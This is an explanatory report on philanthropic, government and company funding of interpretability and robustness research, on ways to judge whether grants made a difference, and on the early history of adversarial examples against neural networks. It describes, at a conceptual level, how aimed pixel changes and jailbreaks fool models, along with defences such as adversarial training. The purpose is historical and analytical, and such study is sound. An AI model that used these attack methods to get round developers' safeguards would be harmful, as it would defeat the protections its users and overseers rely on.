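# Philanthropic and Government Funding of Interpretability and Robustness Research

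## What is being compared, and what counts as opening a research direction?

Interpretability and robustness are two fields of research on neural networks, the machine-learning systems behind current chatbots and image recognisers. Interpretability researchers try to explain, in terms people can understand, how a trained model arrives at its outputs. Robustness researchers try to measure and improve a model's ability to keep working on unusual or hostile inputs. Universities, nonprofit groups and company laboratories do this research, with funding from foundations, government agencies and companies. The main foundation is Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The main government funders are the National Science Foundation (NSF), which supports basic research, and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's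 agency for high-risk projects. Each of these funders has paid people who produced results, but it is harder to tell whether those results depended on its money.

Both fields exist because of how people build neural networks. A training algorithm adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers until the network produces the right outputs on a set of examples. Because nobody writes the rules by hand, researchers can't look them up afterwards.

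Suppose a neural network detects pneumonia in chest X-rays and does well at the hospital where its developers trained it. To find out what drives its diagnoses, a researcher can highlight the pixels that most affected its answer on one image. If the highlighted pixels are on the small metal letter that technicians place at the edge of the picture, and hardly any are on the lungs, the network has learned the wrong thing. This is explainable AI (XAI), the branch of interpretability that gives users explanations of single decisions. DARPA also gave this name to a programme. Another researcher might find the units inside the network that respond to the metal letter, switch them off and check whether the diagnosis changes. This is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the internal parts and computations that cause a model's behaviour.

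The same network can illustrate robustness. Its error rate may climb on images from a second hospital with a different scanner, because the inputs are unusual. An attacker can deliberately cause worse errors by calculating which tiny change to each pixel shifts the network's output most, then making all the changes at once. The network's answer flips from pneumonia to healthy, though a radiologist sees the same picture as before. The altered image is called an adversarial example, and adversarial robustness is the part of the field that deals with such attacks. With a language model, the attack is usually text. The first topic in Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), a call for research on technical AI safety, is jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do something its developers clearly tried to prevent. The call also invited researchers to use interpretability methods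 to find adversarial inputs, so the two fields overlap in places and one grant can belong to both.

### Who pays, and how they choose

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). When it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving, it said it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Other donors have since become more important. Of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient Giving directed to all causes in 2025, over $200 million came from outside Good Ventures. Most of the grants that matter to the history of these two fields were made under the old name.

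A grant from Coefficient Giving typically starts when a staff member spots a person or an organisation, talks to them and writes a short note for senior colleagues. If those colleagues agree that the idea deserves a closer look, an investigation follows. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* puts a typical investigation at one to three months and about 20 hours of the recipient's time, and says complex or multi-year commitments take four to six months. Managers then decide, often within two weeks. A partner such as the Good Ventures Foundation or the Silicon Valley Community Foundation does the legal checks and pays the grant. In 2024 the median wait between approval and payment was 22 days for a US nonprofit and 50 days for a US university.

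Open Philanthropy's *Our Grantmaking So Far* describes rules that let programme officers put up to 40 per cent of their portfolios into grants that senior staff might not find convincing, as long as those staff could imagine agreeing if they knew more. Another 10 per cent needed only basic checks against risk. Half of a portfolio could therefore rest on one specialist's judgement, which matters for new topics because that specialist may be the only person at the funder who understands the proposal.

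The foundation also runs open calls, which it terms requests for proposals. The 2025 call listed 21 research areas, with stars on the favourites and daggers on topics that would face a high bar. Applicants sent a 300-word expression of interest, and Open Philanthropy expected to answer within two weeks and to decide within roughly two months of a full proposal. Grants would typically run from $50,000 to $5 million. Such a list can steer a field. For example, the foundation asked for new ways to find the features that a network represents internally, and preferred work beyond sparse autoencoders, then the most widely studied technique for this. The foundation also acknowledged that the list leaned towards areas its evaluators already knew, which limits how far a call can support unfamiliar research.

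After payment, the foundation requires no formal written report by default, though the law requires one for some kinds of recipient, and the investigator usually checks in every six months or so. Each renewal involves a new investigation. Renewals are common in philanthropy generally. *Mapping Philanthropic Support of Science* (Shekhtman, Gates and Barabási, 2022) used the tax forms of 685,397 US nonprofit organisations from 2010 to 2019 to trace grants to universities and research institutions. It found that 69 per cent of funding relationships continued a year later, compared with 8 per cent in a randomised version of the same network. Relationships that had lasted seven years had a nearly 90 per cent chance of continuing for another year. These data cover all of science and precede most AI safety funding, so they are not direct evidence about Open Philanthropy, but they suggest that a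 long list of grants may be mostly renewals.

NSF works almost the other way round. The researcher brings the question, usually in answer to a published solicitation, and other scientists judge it. NSF gives applicants at least 90 days to prepare a proposal. Outside experts then review it by post, on a panel or both, for intellectual merit (the quality of the research) and broader impacts (its potential value to society). The programme officer weighs their reviews and makes a recommendation, which a division director approves. NSF aims to answer within six months, and the award to a university generally follows within another 30 days. An applicant who uses the whole preparation period can therefore expect the money about ten months after the call. Open Philanthropy would have needed about four months to fund a US university, plus the time taken to write the full proposal, based on the targets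 in its 2025 call and its median payment time in 2024.

Peer review favours proposals that reviewers can recognise as good, and a direction with no researchers yet has no natural reviewers. To get round this, NSF programme officers may take account of high-risk ideas and of the need to build capacity in a promising new area, and early-concept grants for exploratory research go through internal review only. Until December 2025, NSF sought at least three outside reviews for most ordinary proposals. It has since reduced the minimum to two reviews, and McKenzie (2026), in *FYI science policy briefs*, reported that in some cases only one of the reviewers need come from outside the foundation. COSSA, which represents social scientists, adds in *National Science Board Releases Anticipated Merit Review Report* that panels are now optional. NSF gave workload and backlogs as the reasons in a notice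 quoted in the University of Utah's *Changes to NSF Peer Review Process*. These changes came too late to affect the first decade of work on adversarial examples, when the slower three-review system applied.

An NSF award to a university is normally a grant. The university must submit annual and final reports but does not have to deliver a product by a fixed date, and the researcher decides what to publish.

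At DARPA, the research question comes from inside the agency. A programme manager proposes a technical goal, persuades the agency's leaders to back it, and then invites outside teams to compete for the work through a broad agency announcement, DARPA's term for a call for proposals. DARPA (2023) is a guide for staff on writing these announcements and choosing among the proposals. According to DARPA's *Program Managers*, the managers define the challenges and milestones and typically serve for less than five years, which is meant to keep them working quickly. The agency has no laboratories of its own for this work. *The DARPA Model*, a book on its management methods, describes research done entirely under contract with outside organisations, small early payments to test promising concepts, and a willingness to end projects that do not perform.

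A contract gives the agency more control than a grant does. DARPA can require working software, data or a test result by a certain month, and it can require approval of papers before publication if the work does not count as fundamental research. A team that misses its milestones may lose its place in the next phase. This lets the programme manager change course partway through, which NSF and foundations can't easily do after awarding a grant. Starting a programme is slower, because the manager must first make the case for it internally, hold a public competition and arrange contracts.

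The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) uses a similar model to serve the US intelligence agencies. The military services also have research offices: the Office of Naval Research, the Army Research Laboratory and the Air Force Research Laboratory. These offices often support university groups under broad calls that stay open for years, so they can fund topics that no programme manager named.

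Companies fund research mostly by employing researchers. A research manager at a large AI laboratory can move three staff members onto a question without a funding call, a proposal or a public award. Companies also give money, computing time and access to their models to university groups. They decide what their staff may publish, and they rarely disclose what a single line of research cost. This is a problem for anyone studying foundations and agencies, because a company may have been ready to pay for the same work that a grant supported, and no document will record that.

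Under these arrangements, different people choose the research question, so "opening a direction" would look different for each funder. A DARPA programme on a new topic implies that someone at DARPA anticipated the topic. An NSF grant may pay for the first paper in a field without anyone at NSF having anticipated the field. A foundation falls in between, because its staff seek out people but mostly fund what those people already want to do.

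### How much money there is

Official totals exist only for AI as a whole. The foundation's figures come from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The government's figures come from the *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) by NITRD, which coordinates US federal research on computing. NITRD lists funding for programmes mainly about AI separately from the AI share of funding for other programmes. The federal rows below add the two together.

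| Millions of US dollars | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving: AI safety, security and field-building | 168 | 351 | over 1,000 (expected) |
| US federal AI research, all listed agencies | 3,911 | 4,191 (estimate) | 2,823 (request) |
| of which NSF | 825 | 890 | 517 |
| of which DARPA | 322 | 324 | 242 |
| of which other defence | 483 | 531 | 394 |

The ratio between the first two rows would mean very little. In 2024 the federal government spent 23 times as much on AI research as Open Philanthropy committed to AI safety, but most of the federal money had nothing to do with interpretability or robustness. NITRD counts machine vision, language algorithms and brain-inspired chips as core AI research, and its wider total includes a great deal of biomedical data analysis at the National Institutes of Health. NITRD mentions the interpretability of AI systems and their vulnerability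 to adversarial attacks in one of six focus areas for the AI budget, but gives neither its own budget line. The comparison therefore depends on the two fields' share of federal spending, which NITRD does not publish. Two per cent of the 2024 total would be $78 million, nearly half of Open Philanthropy's whole AI portfolio that year, and half a per cent would be $20 million.

Coefficient Giving's total is broad too. It includes technical safety research, security, training programmes and organisations such as Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI. Coefficient Giving reports commitments, while NITRD reports budget authority for each fiscal year, which begins in October. Some of Coefficient Giving's recent grants run for two or three years, so a single large renewal can increase one year's total with money that the recipient will spend much later.

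The 2026 column needs more care than the others because the federal number is the President's request to Congress and the foundation's is a forecast. NITRD says the apparent fall in federal computing research is partly because agencies tend to spend more on such work than they request. That probably explains only a little of the drop in AI. An older NITRD series, which it describes as non-defence, shows a request of $3,316 million for 2025, while the newer table's estimate for that year, without the defence rows, is about $3,337 million. The two series may not match exactly in scope, but a gap of that size cannot account for a fall of a third.

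Defence also explains why NITRD documents give two totals for 2024. The older series has $2,978 million and the newer table has $3,911 million, and most of the difference is DARPA and the military. IARPA takes part in NITRD but has no row in the budget tables. Companies do not appear at all. Totals can therefore show that the foundation's AI giving has grown very fast while the federal request has shrunk, but not who paid for a given idea or who paid for it first.

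### What difference a grant can make

Economists and charity evaluators use "additionality" for research that would not have happened, or would have happened later, without a grant. Every claim about additionality compares what happened with what would have happened if the funder had kept its money. Nobody can observe the second, so every such claim is an inference.

A grant opens a research direction if it pays for the first work on it, or for people to enter it before other money is available. A grant can instead add to a direction that already has results, researchers and other funders, or replace money that would have come anyway.

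Suppose a foundation gives a recent graduate $150,000 to spend a year studying whether small changes to sensor readings can fool a neural network that forecasts the weather. No one has published on the question. Two agencies have turned her down, and she would otherwise accept an offer from an insurance firm. She finds that the attack works, and within two years four other groups are studying it, so the foundation has opened a research direction.

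Five years later, some 15 groups work on the problem, and NSF names it in a solicitation. One of the groups wins $600,000, hires two doctoral students and extends the attack to flood warnings. The resulting papers may be very good, and they would not exist without the award. But the direction would have continued without them, so NSF added to an existing direction.

Now suppose a weather company has already offered to pay the full cost of a study by another of these groups, but the professor takes a foundation's grant instead because it comes with fewer conditions. The same people publish the same paper in the same month, so the foundation's money has replaced the company's. The company might then give the money it saved to a laboratory that had none. In that case, the grant's effect was to make money available for another laboratory's work, which its description doesn't mention.

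Real grants are less clear-cut than these. Without the grant, a laboratory might have done half the work anyway, or all of it a year later, and a year's delay can matter a lot in a fast-moving field. General-purpose funding can also open a direction that nobody at the funder chose. If a student on a broad fellowship writes the first paper on a topic, the fellowship opened that direction by the definition above. The funding can count as additional even if the funder doesn't deserve credit for foresight.

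Whether a grant opened a direction also depends on how narrowly one defines the direction. Attacks on weather models could count as a new direction or as one more case of adversarial examples. An observer can credit almost any grant with opening a direction by describing its topic narrowly enough, or deny it that credit by describing the topic broadly. The best way to avoid this bias is probably to define the direction first, at a level that researchers recognised at the time, and then look up the funders.

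Coefficient Giving compares causes partly by neglectedness, which it defines as the amount of philanthropic resources a cause already attracts. Other things equal, a dollar should go further where there are fewer of them. This is a sensible but rough guide to additionality. It applies to a whole cause before any grant is made, and the definition excludes government and company money, so a topic could count as neglected even while NSF and three AI companies were supporting work on it. The federal equivalent gives even less guidance. NITRD describes government AI research as work that "intentionally complements industry investments", but offers no test of whether a given programme met that aim.

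Coefficient Giving also makes the much stronger historical claim that from 2015 it "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security". If that is true of interpretability and robustness in particular, its early grants should have reached people who had no other funding for the work. Checking this depends partly on the dates of funding, which grant pages, award lists and acknowledgements in papers can help establish.

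## How can funding records show whether money made a difference?

Foundations, agencies and universities keep funding records to satisfy auditors, legislators and sponsors, not to find out what would have happened without the money. Readers who know what is missing from the records can still use them to rule out some explanations and judge others more likely.

### What the records leave out

A foundation's grant page usually gives the recipient, the amount, the date and a sentence or two on the purpose. The foundation decides which grants to publish and how much to write about each. If a grant is for general support of an organisation, the page doesn't show how much of the money went to interpretability and how much to rent. If the recipient passes the money on to individual researchers, their names may not appear.

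US nonprofits also have to report their grants on tax forms, which cover gifts that a foundation might not advertise. These forms have gaps too. Shekhtman and colleagues, who used them to map philanthropic support of science, estimate that donors earmark for research only 30 to 40 per cent of the money they give universities. The forms also list each grant under the organisation that paid it, so someone searching for Open Philanthropy might miss a grant that it recommended but the Silicon Valley Community Foundation paid.

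Each entry in NSF's online award search names the lead researcher and university and gives the dates, the amount, and an abstract of the planned work. The main omission is rejected proposals. A list of these would be the best evidence of what happens without a grant, because some of the researchers found other money and others dropped the idea. NSF keeps rejected proposals confidential, and foundations rarely publish theirs.

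An abstract also describes a plan, which the researcher may not follow. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) gives the example of Mario Capecchi, a scientist at the University of Utah. In 1980 he asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two but urged him to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought it had almost no chance of working. NIH funded the application anyway, and Capecchi put almost all his effort into the third project. Within four years he had strong evidence that the method worked, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work that came from it. A historian relying only on the reviewers' advice would have missed the most important work the grant paid for.

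DARPA's records show what the agency planned more clearly than which teams it funded. A broad agency announcement shows what DARPA wanted and when it started looking for teams, but it is published before any are chosen. DARPA's annual budget books for Congress describe programmes and give their planned spending, but they don't list the teams, and the public volumes leave out classified work. Federal contract databases list the main contractors, but a university that worked as a subcontractor can be hard to find.

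A paper's acknowledgements are the natural place to look for the funders of a particular result, but many papers don't name any. *Funding Data from Publication Acknowledgements* (2016) reports that only 20 to 50 per cent of papers in engineering, mathematics, psychology and several clinical fields named a funder.

Databases also lose some of the funding information that researchers report. Dalsgaard, Silva and Ai (2026), in *Linking Global Science Funding to Research Publications*, examined Web of Science, a database that many studies of this kind use. It had funding information for 5 per cent of new papers in 2005 and for more than half in 2021, so a graph of funded papers over those years would climb steeply even if funding had stayed flat. They also tried to match 7.4 million different versions of funders' names to known organisations. They failed on 0.1 per cent of the names that appeared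 at least 1,000 times, and on about 73 per cent of those that appeared ten times or fewer. A small foundation that paid for an early, unfashionable study is therefore much more likely to be missing from the data than NSF is. Open Philanthropy's funding is also hard to trace because researchers may thank it under its old name, its new name or the name of Good Ventures.

### Four tests

Despite these gaps, the records can answer four questions about a grant:

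- Timing: did the money come before the first results?
- Track record: had the grantee already published on the topic?
- Other funders: who else was paying for the work?
- Change of topic: did the grantee work on different things afterwards?

The strongest evidence that a grant started a new line of research would be a combination of early funding, a grantee new to the topic, no other funders and a lasting change in what the grantee studied, though any of these signs can mislead.

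Timing seems the simplest thing to check. If a team published its main result in May and a foundation first gave it money in September, the grant didn't pay for that result. A grant that came before a result didn't necessarily pay for it either, because researchers often start before they have the money. NIH panels ask for so much preliminary evidence that, as Azoulay and colleagues note, many applicants submit research that is already well developed. A grant in March can appear to have led to a paper in December even though the decisive experiment took place the previous summer. Formal dates can also make a grant look too late, because a team may begin work as soon as a funder promises the money and put out its first draft before the award officially starts.

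The test also requires a start date for the research direction, which publication counts can roughly estimate. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, counted papers from 1985 to 2019 on 11 subjects, including explainability and robustness, in three research databases. They adjusted their search terms until about 90 per cent of a sample of the results were relevant. Research on AI safety as a whole grew markedly after 2015. Interpretability (including explainable AI) contributed most to that growth, and adversarial robustness also grew strongly. So a 2019 grant for either topic was made when the literature was already expanding fast, unlike a 2014 grant, which came before most of the growth.

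These curves can't show the month in which a research direction began, and they probably mix old directions with new ones. In the whole collection, 1,910 papers had the keyword "deep learning", but 1,017 had "decision trees" and 929 had "fuzzy systems", older methods that are often easier to understand than neural networks. Some of the explainability papers may therefore belong to a tradition that developed independently of the funders discussed here. Juric and colleagues also warn that the number of outlets grew over the period and that much interesting safety work appeared only in preprints or blog posts. A curve based on journals and conferences will tend to date the start of such work too late, so funders who arrived after it began will seem to have arrived earlier in its development than they did.

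A grantee's earlier publications are easy to look up but hard to interpret. If a professor had published six papers on adversarial examples before the grant, the money probably added to an existing direction. But it may have paid for a doctoral student who was new to the topic, and the grant page will list only the professor. A lack of earlier papers doesn't prove that a new entrant needed the grant either, since people often choose a topic before looking for money. Earlier papers can also hide a grant's effect. If someone had written one paper on the topic in her evenings and was about to give up, a grant that let her continue full-time might matter more than one that drew in a newcomer, but her paper would make it look as if she would have continued anyway.

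If a project has several funders, that suggests it might have gone ahead without any one of them. Shekhtman and colleagues found that donors tend to fund the same recipients. Two funders that shared one recipient were 135 times as likely as a random pair to share another. They could also use grants from 2018 to predict who would fund whom in 2019. Given one donor and recipient linked by a grant in 2019 and another two that weren't, their method would rank the linked pair higher about 87 per cent of the time. A recipient with one donor may therefore be able to find others. But these figures describe whole institutions. Knowing that MIT had 284 foundation donors in 2019 tells us very little about which other funders one laboratory there could have turned to.

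The first funder may have been necessary even if a second one joined later. An agency, for example, may have joined only because a foundation's early grant produced something worth extending. A researcher with four active grants also has good reason to thank all four sponsors, so some names in an acknowledgement reflect a sponsor's reporting rules more than any contribution to the paper. A company that paid an author's salary, however, may appear only in the list of affiliations.

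A change in a researcher's topic comes closest to measuring additionality, but it needs the most careful interpretation. Researchers learn to describe old work in a funder's vocabulary, so a change in titles may only be a change in wording. Whole fields also change topic at once. A laboratory that took a grant in 2022 may have been studying large language models by 2024, but so were thousands of laboratories that received nothing. Only a comparison with similar researchers who didn't get the grant can separate its effect from the field's overall shift. A grant can also make a difference without producing any visible change, by keeping a researcher on a topic she would otherwise have left.

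### When the terms of a grant change the research

Azoulay and colleagues made such a comparison in the life sciences. They studied investigators at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a nonprofit that selects scientists and lets them choose their projects. HHMI appoints them for five years and typically renews the appointment at least once. It is lenient about results at the first review, and it gives scientists whose appointments end two more years of funding while they look for other support. A standard NIH grant, by contrast, pays for a defined project for three to five years and is hard to renew if the project fails.

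HHMI chooses people who are already outstanding, so the economists compared its appointees with NIH-funded scientists in the same subfields who had won prestigious early-career prizes, rather than with a random group of NIH grantees. They gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the appointees on the factors HHMI uses in its selection. Then they measured how much each group's work changed after the appointment.

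Appointment as an HHMI investigator raised the number of papers a scientist published by an estimated 39 per cent, and the number among the top 1 per cent by citations by 96 per cent. HHMI investigators also produced 35 per cent more flops, meaning papers that drew fewer citations than the author's least-cited earlier work. One would expect more flops from people taking bigger risks, and the increase is hard to explain if HHMI had merely picked scientists whose careers were already rising. The investigators' papers had keywords that were newer, both to science and to the scientists themselves, and a wider range of journals cited the papers.

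The evidence that HHMI's support changed the research is fairly strong for a study without random assignment, but it is weaker on which part of the support was responsible. HHMI investigators also gained resources, prestige, contact with one another and perhaps better students, and the economists could only partly address these explanations. For interpretability and robustness, this is a reason to be cautious about attributing differences in research to whether the funder is public or private. If foundation grantees turned out to explore more than DARPA contractors, the reason could be long, flexible grants, which a government agency could also offer.

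### A paper with nine funders

The acknowledgement in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, March 2026) shows how hard it is to assign credit. The paper describes an AI agent that designs its own experiments to explain what individual parts of a language model do. On six tasks from the literature, the agent's explanations seemed competitive with those of human researchers. The comparison was unreliable, partly because the language model behind the agent had memorised at least one of the published answers.

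The eight authors thank nine funders. They name the Israel Science Foundation and the European Research Council first, then list additional support from the Army Research Laboratory, DARPA's AIQ programme, Hyundai Motor Company and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab. Coefficient Giving supported four of the authors. One of those four also had a scholarship from Israel's Council for Higher Education, and a fifth author had an NSF graduate fellowship.

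The timing test gives only a partial answer here. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic released in 2025, so the experiments date from that year or later. The army's award number contains a 24 and DARPA's a 25, which normally indicate the fiscal year of the award. The army money therefore probably came before the experiments, and the DARPA money around the same time or earlier. The acknowledgement includes no award number or date for Coefficient Giving's support.

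All four people whom Coefficient Giving supported had already published on related questions, which suggests they were already working in this direction. Nikhil Prakash, for instance, had led one of the analyses that the agent tried to reproduce. But if the foundation had also supported some of that earlier work, its largest effect may have come years before this paper, and only the acknowledgements in the earlier papers could show it. It is too soon to look for a change in their research topics.

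The other funders' shares of the credit depend on the rule for dividing it. If every funder counts the paper as its own, each of the nine has one paper. If they share it equally, each gets a ninth. If credit is divided by the number of authors supported, Coefficient Giving gets half, because it supported four of the eight. None of these figures measures what a funder changed. The project may have needed both the foundation's support for some authors and DARPA's support for others, or any two of the nine funders might have been able to cover the whole cost. The acknowledgement is consistent with both possibilities. It also doesn't identify who paid for the agent's 6,382 tool calls, made while running on a commercial model.

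### Putting a number on additionality

A simple calculation shows how much depends on what people assume about the missing alternative. Take a grant of $300,000 for a project that succeeds. Let *p* be the chance that the project would have gone ahead at the same time with other money. If it had not gone ahead, the field would have waited *H* years for another team to reach the same result. The expected gain from the grant, in years, is then

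(1 − *p*) × *H*.

The table gives the gain, and the cost of each year gained, for two values of *H*. All the numbers are invented.

| Chance the project would have gone ahead anyway | Gain if the next team is 1 year behind | Cost per year gained | Gain if the next team is 4 years behind | Cost per year gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 years | $333,000 | 3.6 years | $83,000 |
| 50% | 0.5 years | $600,000 | 2.0 years | $150,000 |
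| 90% | 0.1 years | $3,000,000 | 0.4 years | $750,000 |

The grant, team and paper are the same in every cell, but the cost of a year's progress varies by a factor of 36 because it depends on two quantities that no funding record contains.

Estimates of what a grant achieved are least stable when the project would probably have happened anyway, which is common in a field with several funders. If the next team was four years behind, a grant to a project with an 80 per cent chance of going ahead without it gained 0.8 years on average. At a 95 per cent chance, the gain was 0.2 years. Two people could agree that the work would "very likely" have gone ahead and still differ fourfold on what the grant achieved.

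Other funders might have provided the money, but six months later. Adding *p* × 0.5 to the formula accounts for this delay. When other funding was 90 per cent likely, as in the bottom right of the table, the gain more than doubles, from 0.4 years to 0.85. When it was 10 per cent likely, the gain rises only from 3.6 years to 3.65. So for a grant that other funders might well have made, an investigator should put as much effort into finding out how soon they would have made it as into finding out whether they would have made it at all.

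The four tests can narrow the range of *p* but can't give its exact value. A rejection letter from another funder would lower *p*, and an unused offer would raise it. The formula also omits benefits other than the result, such as a student entering the field on a small grant, who may stay for decades.

When a project has several funders, their separate effects don't add up to the total gain. If the project needs two grants and would fail without either, each funder's calculated effect is the full gain, so the two add up to twice what was achieved. If either grant would have been enough, each funder's calculated effect is zero, even though the project needed at least one of the grants. A funder's estimate of its own effect can therefore be honest but useless for dividing credit among the nine funders of the interpretability paper.

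### What studies of funding records have found

Gene editing is a useful precedent because agencies and foundations both paid for it. CRISPR was first studied in basic biology, as a defence that bacteria use against viruses, and later became a tool for editing genes. *Funding CRISPR* (Fajardo-Ortiz, Hornbostel and colleagues, 2022) examined who had paid for which part. Starting from 22,834 papers, it compared the vocabulary of those that acknowledged four large US agencies with the vocabulary of those that acknowledged four large US philanthropies. Papers funded by NSF and the Department of Energy dealt with both the bacterial system and the editing technology. Papers funded by three of the four philanthropies focused more on the technology, while the profile of the fourth, HHMI, resembled those of NIH and the Department of Defense.

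They then drew two networks linking the most-cited papers to their US funders, one for the University of California and one for Harvard, MIT and the Broad Institute combined. At the University of California, the Department of Energy and NSF supported most of the leading work on the bacterial system. In both networks, NIH was central to developing the technology, and philanthropies usually funded that work alongside it. In the Harvard, MIT and Broad network, 16 of the 28 funders were philanthropic, and 97 of the 111 papers were about the technology.

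In this case, government money did more for the basic discovery, and foundations concentrated on developing it. That is roughly the opposite of the role Coefficient Giving claims for itself in AI safety. The study's design may have exaggerated the pattern. The networks include only highly cited papers and funders with at least three such papers, so a small foundation that paid for one decisive early study would not appear. Fajardo-Ortiz and colleagues also state that acknowledgements don't allow them to separate each source's impact on a project.

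The tax-form map covers far more money but contains less information about ideas. Shekhtman and colleagues estimate that by the end of the 2010s, US philanthropy was giving about $30 billion a year to institutions that do research, of which donors explicitly designated nearly $4 billion for research or health. Its distribution differed from the government's in two ways that bear on additionality. First, the top 200 recipients received about 80 per cent of NIH and NSF grants but only around a third of philanthropic grants, so philanthropy reached many recipients that seldom got federal money. Second, about 35 per cent of philanthropic grants went to recipients in the donor's own state, compared with the 5 per cent or so expected if location made no difference. A foundation may therefore be the first to fund a laboratory because it is nearby, so early support isn't necessarily evidence of foresight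 about the topic.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examines the funders listed in the Scopus database for 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share with company funding rose from 4 per cent in 2016 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022. From 2018 to 2022, public or nonprofit funders supported 51 per cent of papers, companies supported 10 per cent, and the rest had no listed funder. In machine learning, 53 per cent had no listed funder.

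Many of the papers that acknowledge no funding must still have cost someone money. Company researchers have little reason to list their employer as a funder, and the study counts only acknowledged funding, not authors' affiliations, which Gnewuch and Ruas say lowers the figures for industry. Scopus also lacked NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences. Their data show that 12 per cent of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4 per cent of papers with other funders and 2 per cent of papers with none. But companies may choose groups that are already doing well, a problem the HHMI study tried hard to reduce.

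*Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) examined 104,226 papers from many sciences, published between 2018 and 2025, that cited large AI models. One language model was used to judge whether each paper merely mentioned an AI model, used it unchanged or built on it, and another to extract the funders. Publicly funded papers were more likely to use models unchanged and to use models whose weights anyone can download. Privately funded papers were more likely to build on models, and papers supported by cloud credits from companies were less likely to use downloadable ones. As with HHMI, the form of support seems to matter as well as its source, but the study can't establish this because researchers who already wanted a closed model would have sought the credits that gave access to it. Also, 44 per cent of papers had no funding section, so the comparison group of papers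 without an identified funder includes many that somebody paid for.

The two studies also classify funders differently. Gnewuch and Ruas separate companies from all other funders, which groups Open Philanthropy with NSF, while Trišović and Sivaloganathan separate public from private money, which groups Open Philanthropy with Google. The interpretability paper with nine funders would count as industry-funded under the first rule, because of Hyundai, and as mixed under the second, and neither label would show that Coefficient Giving contributed.

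No published study appears to have applied these methods to AI safety funding. People have compared yearly totals of safety grants with counts of papers on each topic, but even if both rise together, that doesn't link any grant to any paper. A proper study would match dated grants to the people they paid, follow those people's papers before and after, and compare them with similar researchers who received nothing. Some of the data exist. Fajardo-Ortiz and colleagues note that 33 US public research universities have been linking their sponsors and project spending to papers and patents, which could show who all the funders were and how much each contributed. The funders' own files, including the list of applicants Open Philanthropy rejected in its 2025 call, are probably the best source for the comparison group.

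## Who paid for the first research on adversarial robustness?

In the 2000s, well before neural networks became the main target, researchers mostly studied how to fool spam filters and malware detectors. In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi, Pedro Domingos and colleagues at the University of Washington treated spam filtering as a game in which the sender looks for the easiest change that will get a message through and the filter's designer tries to allow for it. In 2013 Battista Biggio and colleagues, mostly at the University of Cagliari in Italy, got malicious PDF files past several kinds of classifier, including small neural networks, by calculating which changes to a file would lower the detector's score most.

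Computer-security budgets paid for some of the first research on adversarial robustness. At Berkeley, one of the main places doing this research, NSF supported it through TRUST, a research centre on secure computing. The field already had a survey by 2010, which *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) cites along with attacks from 2006 that tampered with the training data of real systems.

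Researchers were studying attacks on machine learning years before Open Philanthropy existed. Narrower research on the adversarial robustness of neural networks has a fairly clear starting date, December 2013.

### The first attacks on neural networks

That month, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported two findings in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. The first, on interpretability, was that individual units inside a network seemed no more meaningful than random combinations of units. The second, on robustness, was the adversarial example. Given an image and a wrong label, they searched for the smallest change to the image that would make the network assign that label. They found a change that was hard to see for every image they tried, on every network they studied.

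Random noise did far less harm than distortions aimed at a classifier's weaknesses. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a classifier still got about half the images right under noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, but it got none right under an aimed distortion about a sixteenth as large. Altered images also fooled some networks trained on entirely different data, so the problem was not limited to one model.

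"Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks" had seven authors. Three worked at Google, three at New York University (one of them also at Facebook), and one, Ian Goodfellow, at the University of Montreal. Google evidently paid for part of the work through salaries. The paper has no acknowledgements, and the sponsors of the work at the two universities are unknown.

A year later Goodfellow had moved to Google, where he, Shlens and Szegedy wrote *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like simple linear formulas, which multiply each pixel by a weight and add up the results. Suppose an image has *n* pixels and the weights have an average size of *m*. Shifting every pixel by a tiny amount ε, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative, raises the total by ε × *m* × *n*. This increase grows with the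 number of pixels, so it can be large even when the change to each pixel is too small to notice.

This led to the fast attack in the earlier X-ray example, which needs only a single calculation per image. The attack was fast enough that they could also generate new adversarial examples throughout training and teach the network to classify them correctly, a method called adversarial training. It cut one network's error rate on such examples from 89.4 per cent to 17.9 per cent. In the acknowledgements, they thank colleagues and software developers but name no funder.

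Google's funding does well on most of the four tests. It came before the results, and it paid for people who stayed with the topic. Goodfellow went on to work on attacks that still work after being printed and photographed, and on cleverhans, a public collection of attack software. The funding does worst on the test of other funders, because universities employed more than half of the first paper's authors and Biggio's group had published a closely related method a few months earlier. Without Google, someone would probably have found adversarial examples in large image classifiers fairly soon, though the finding might not have reached the same audience.

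The US Army Research Laboratory was also an early funder. It sponsored work by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University on defensive distillation, which in 2015 looked like one of the most promising defences. The method trains one network, then trains a second of the same size on the first one's output probabilities instead of the original labels. Existing attacks succeeded on 95 per cent of images against an ordinary network and 0.5 per cent against a distilled one.

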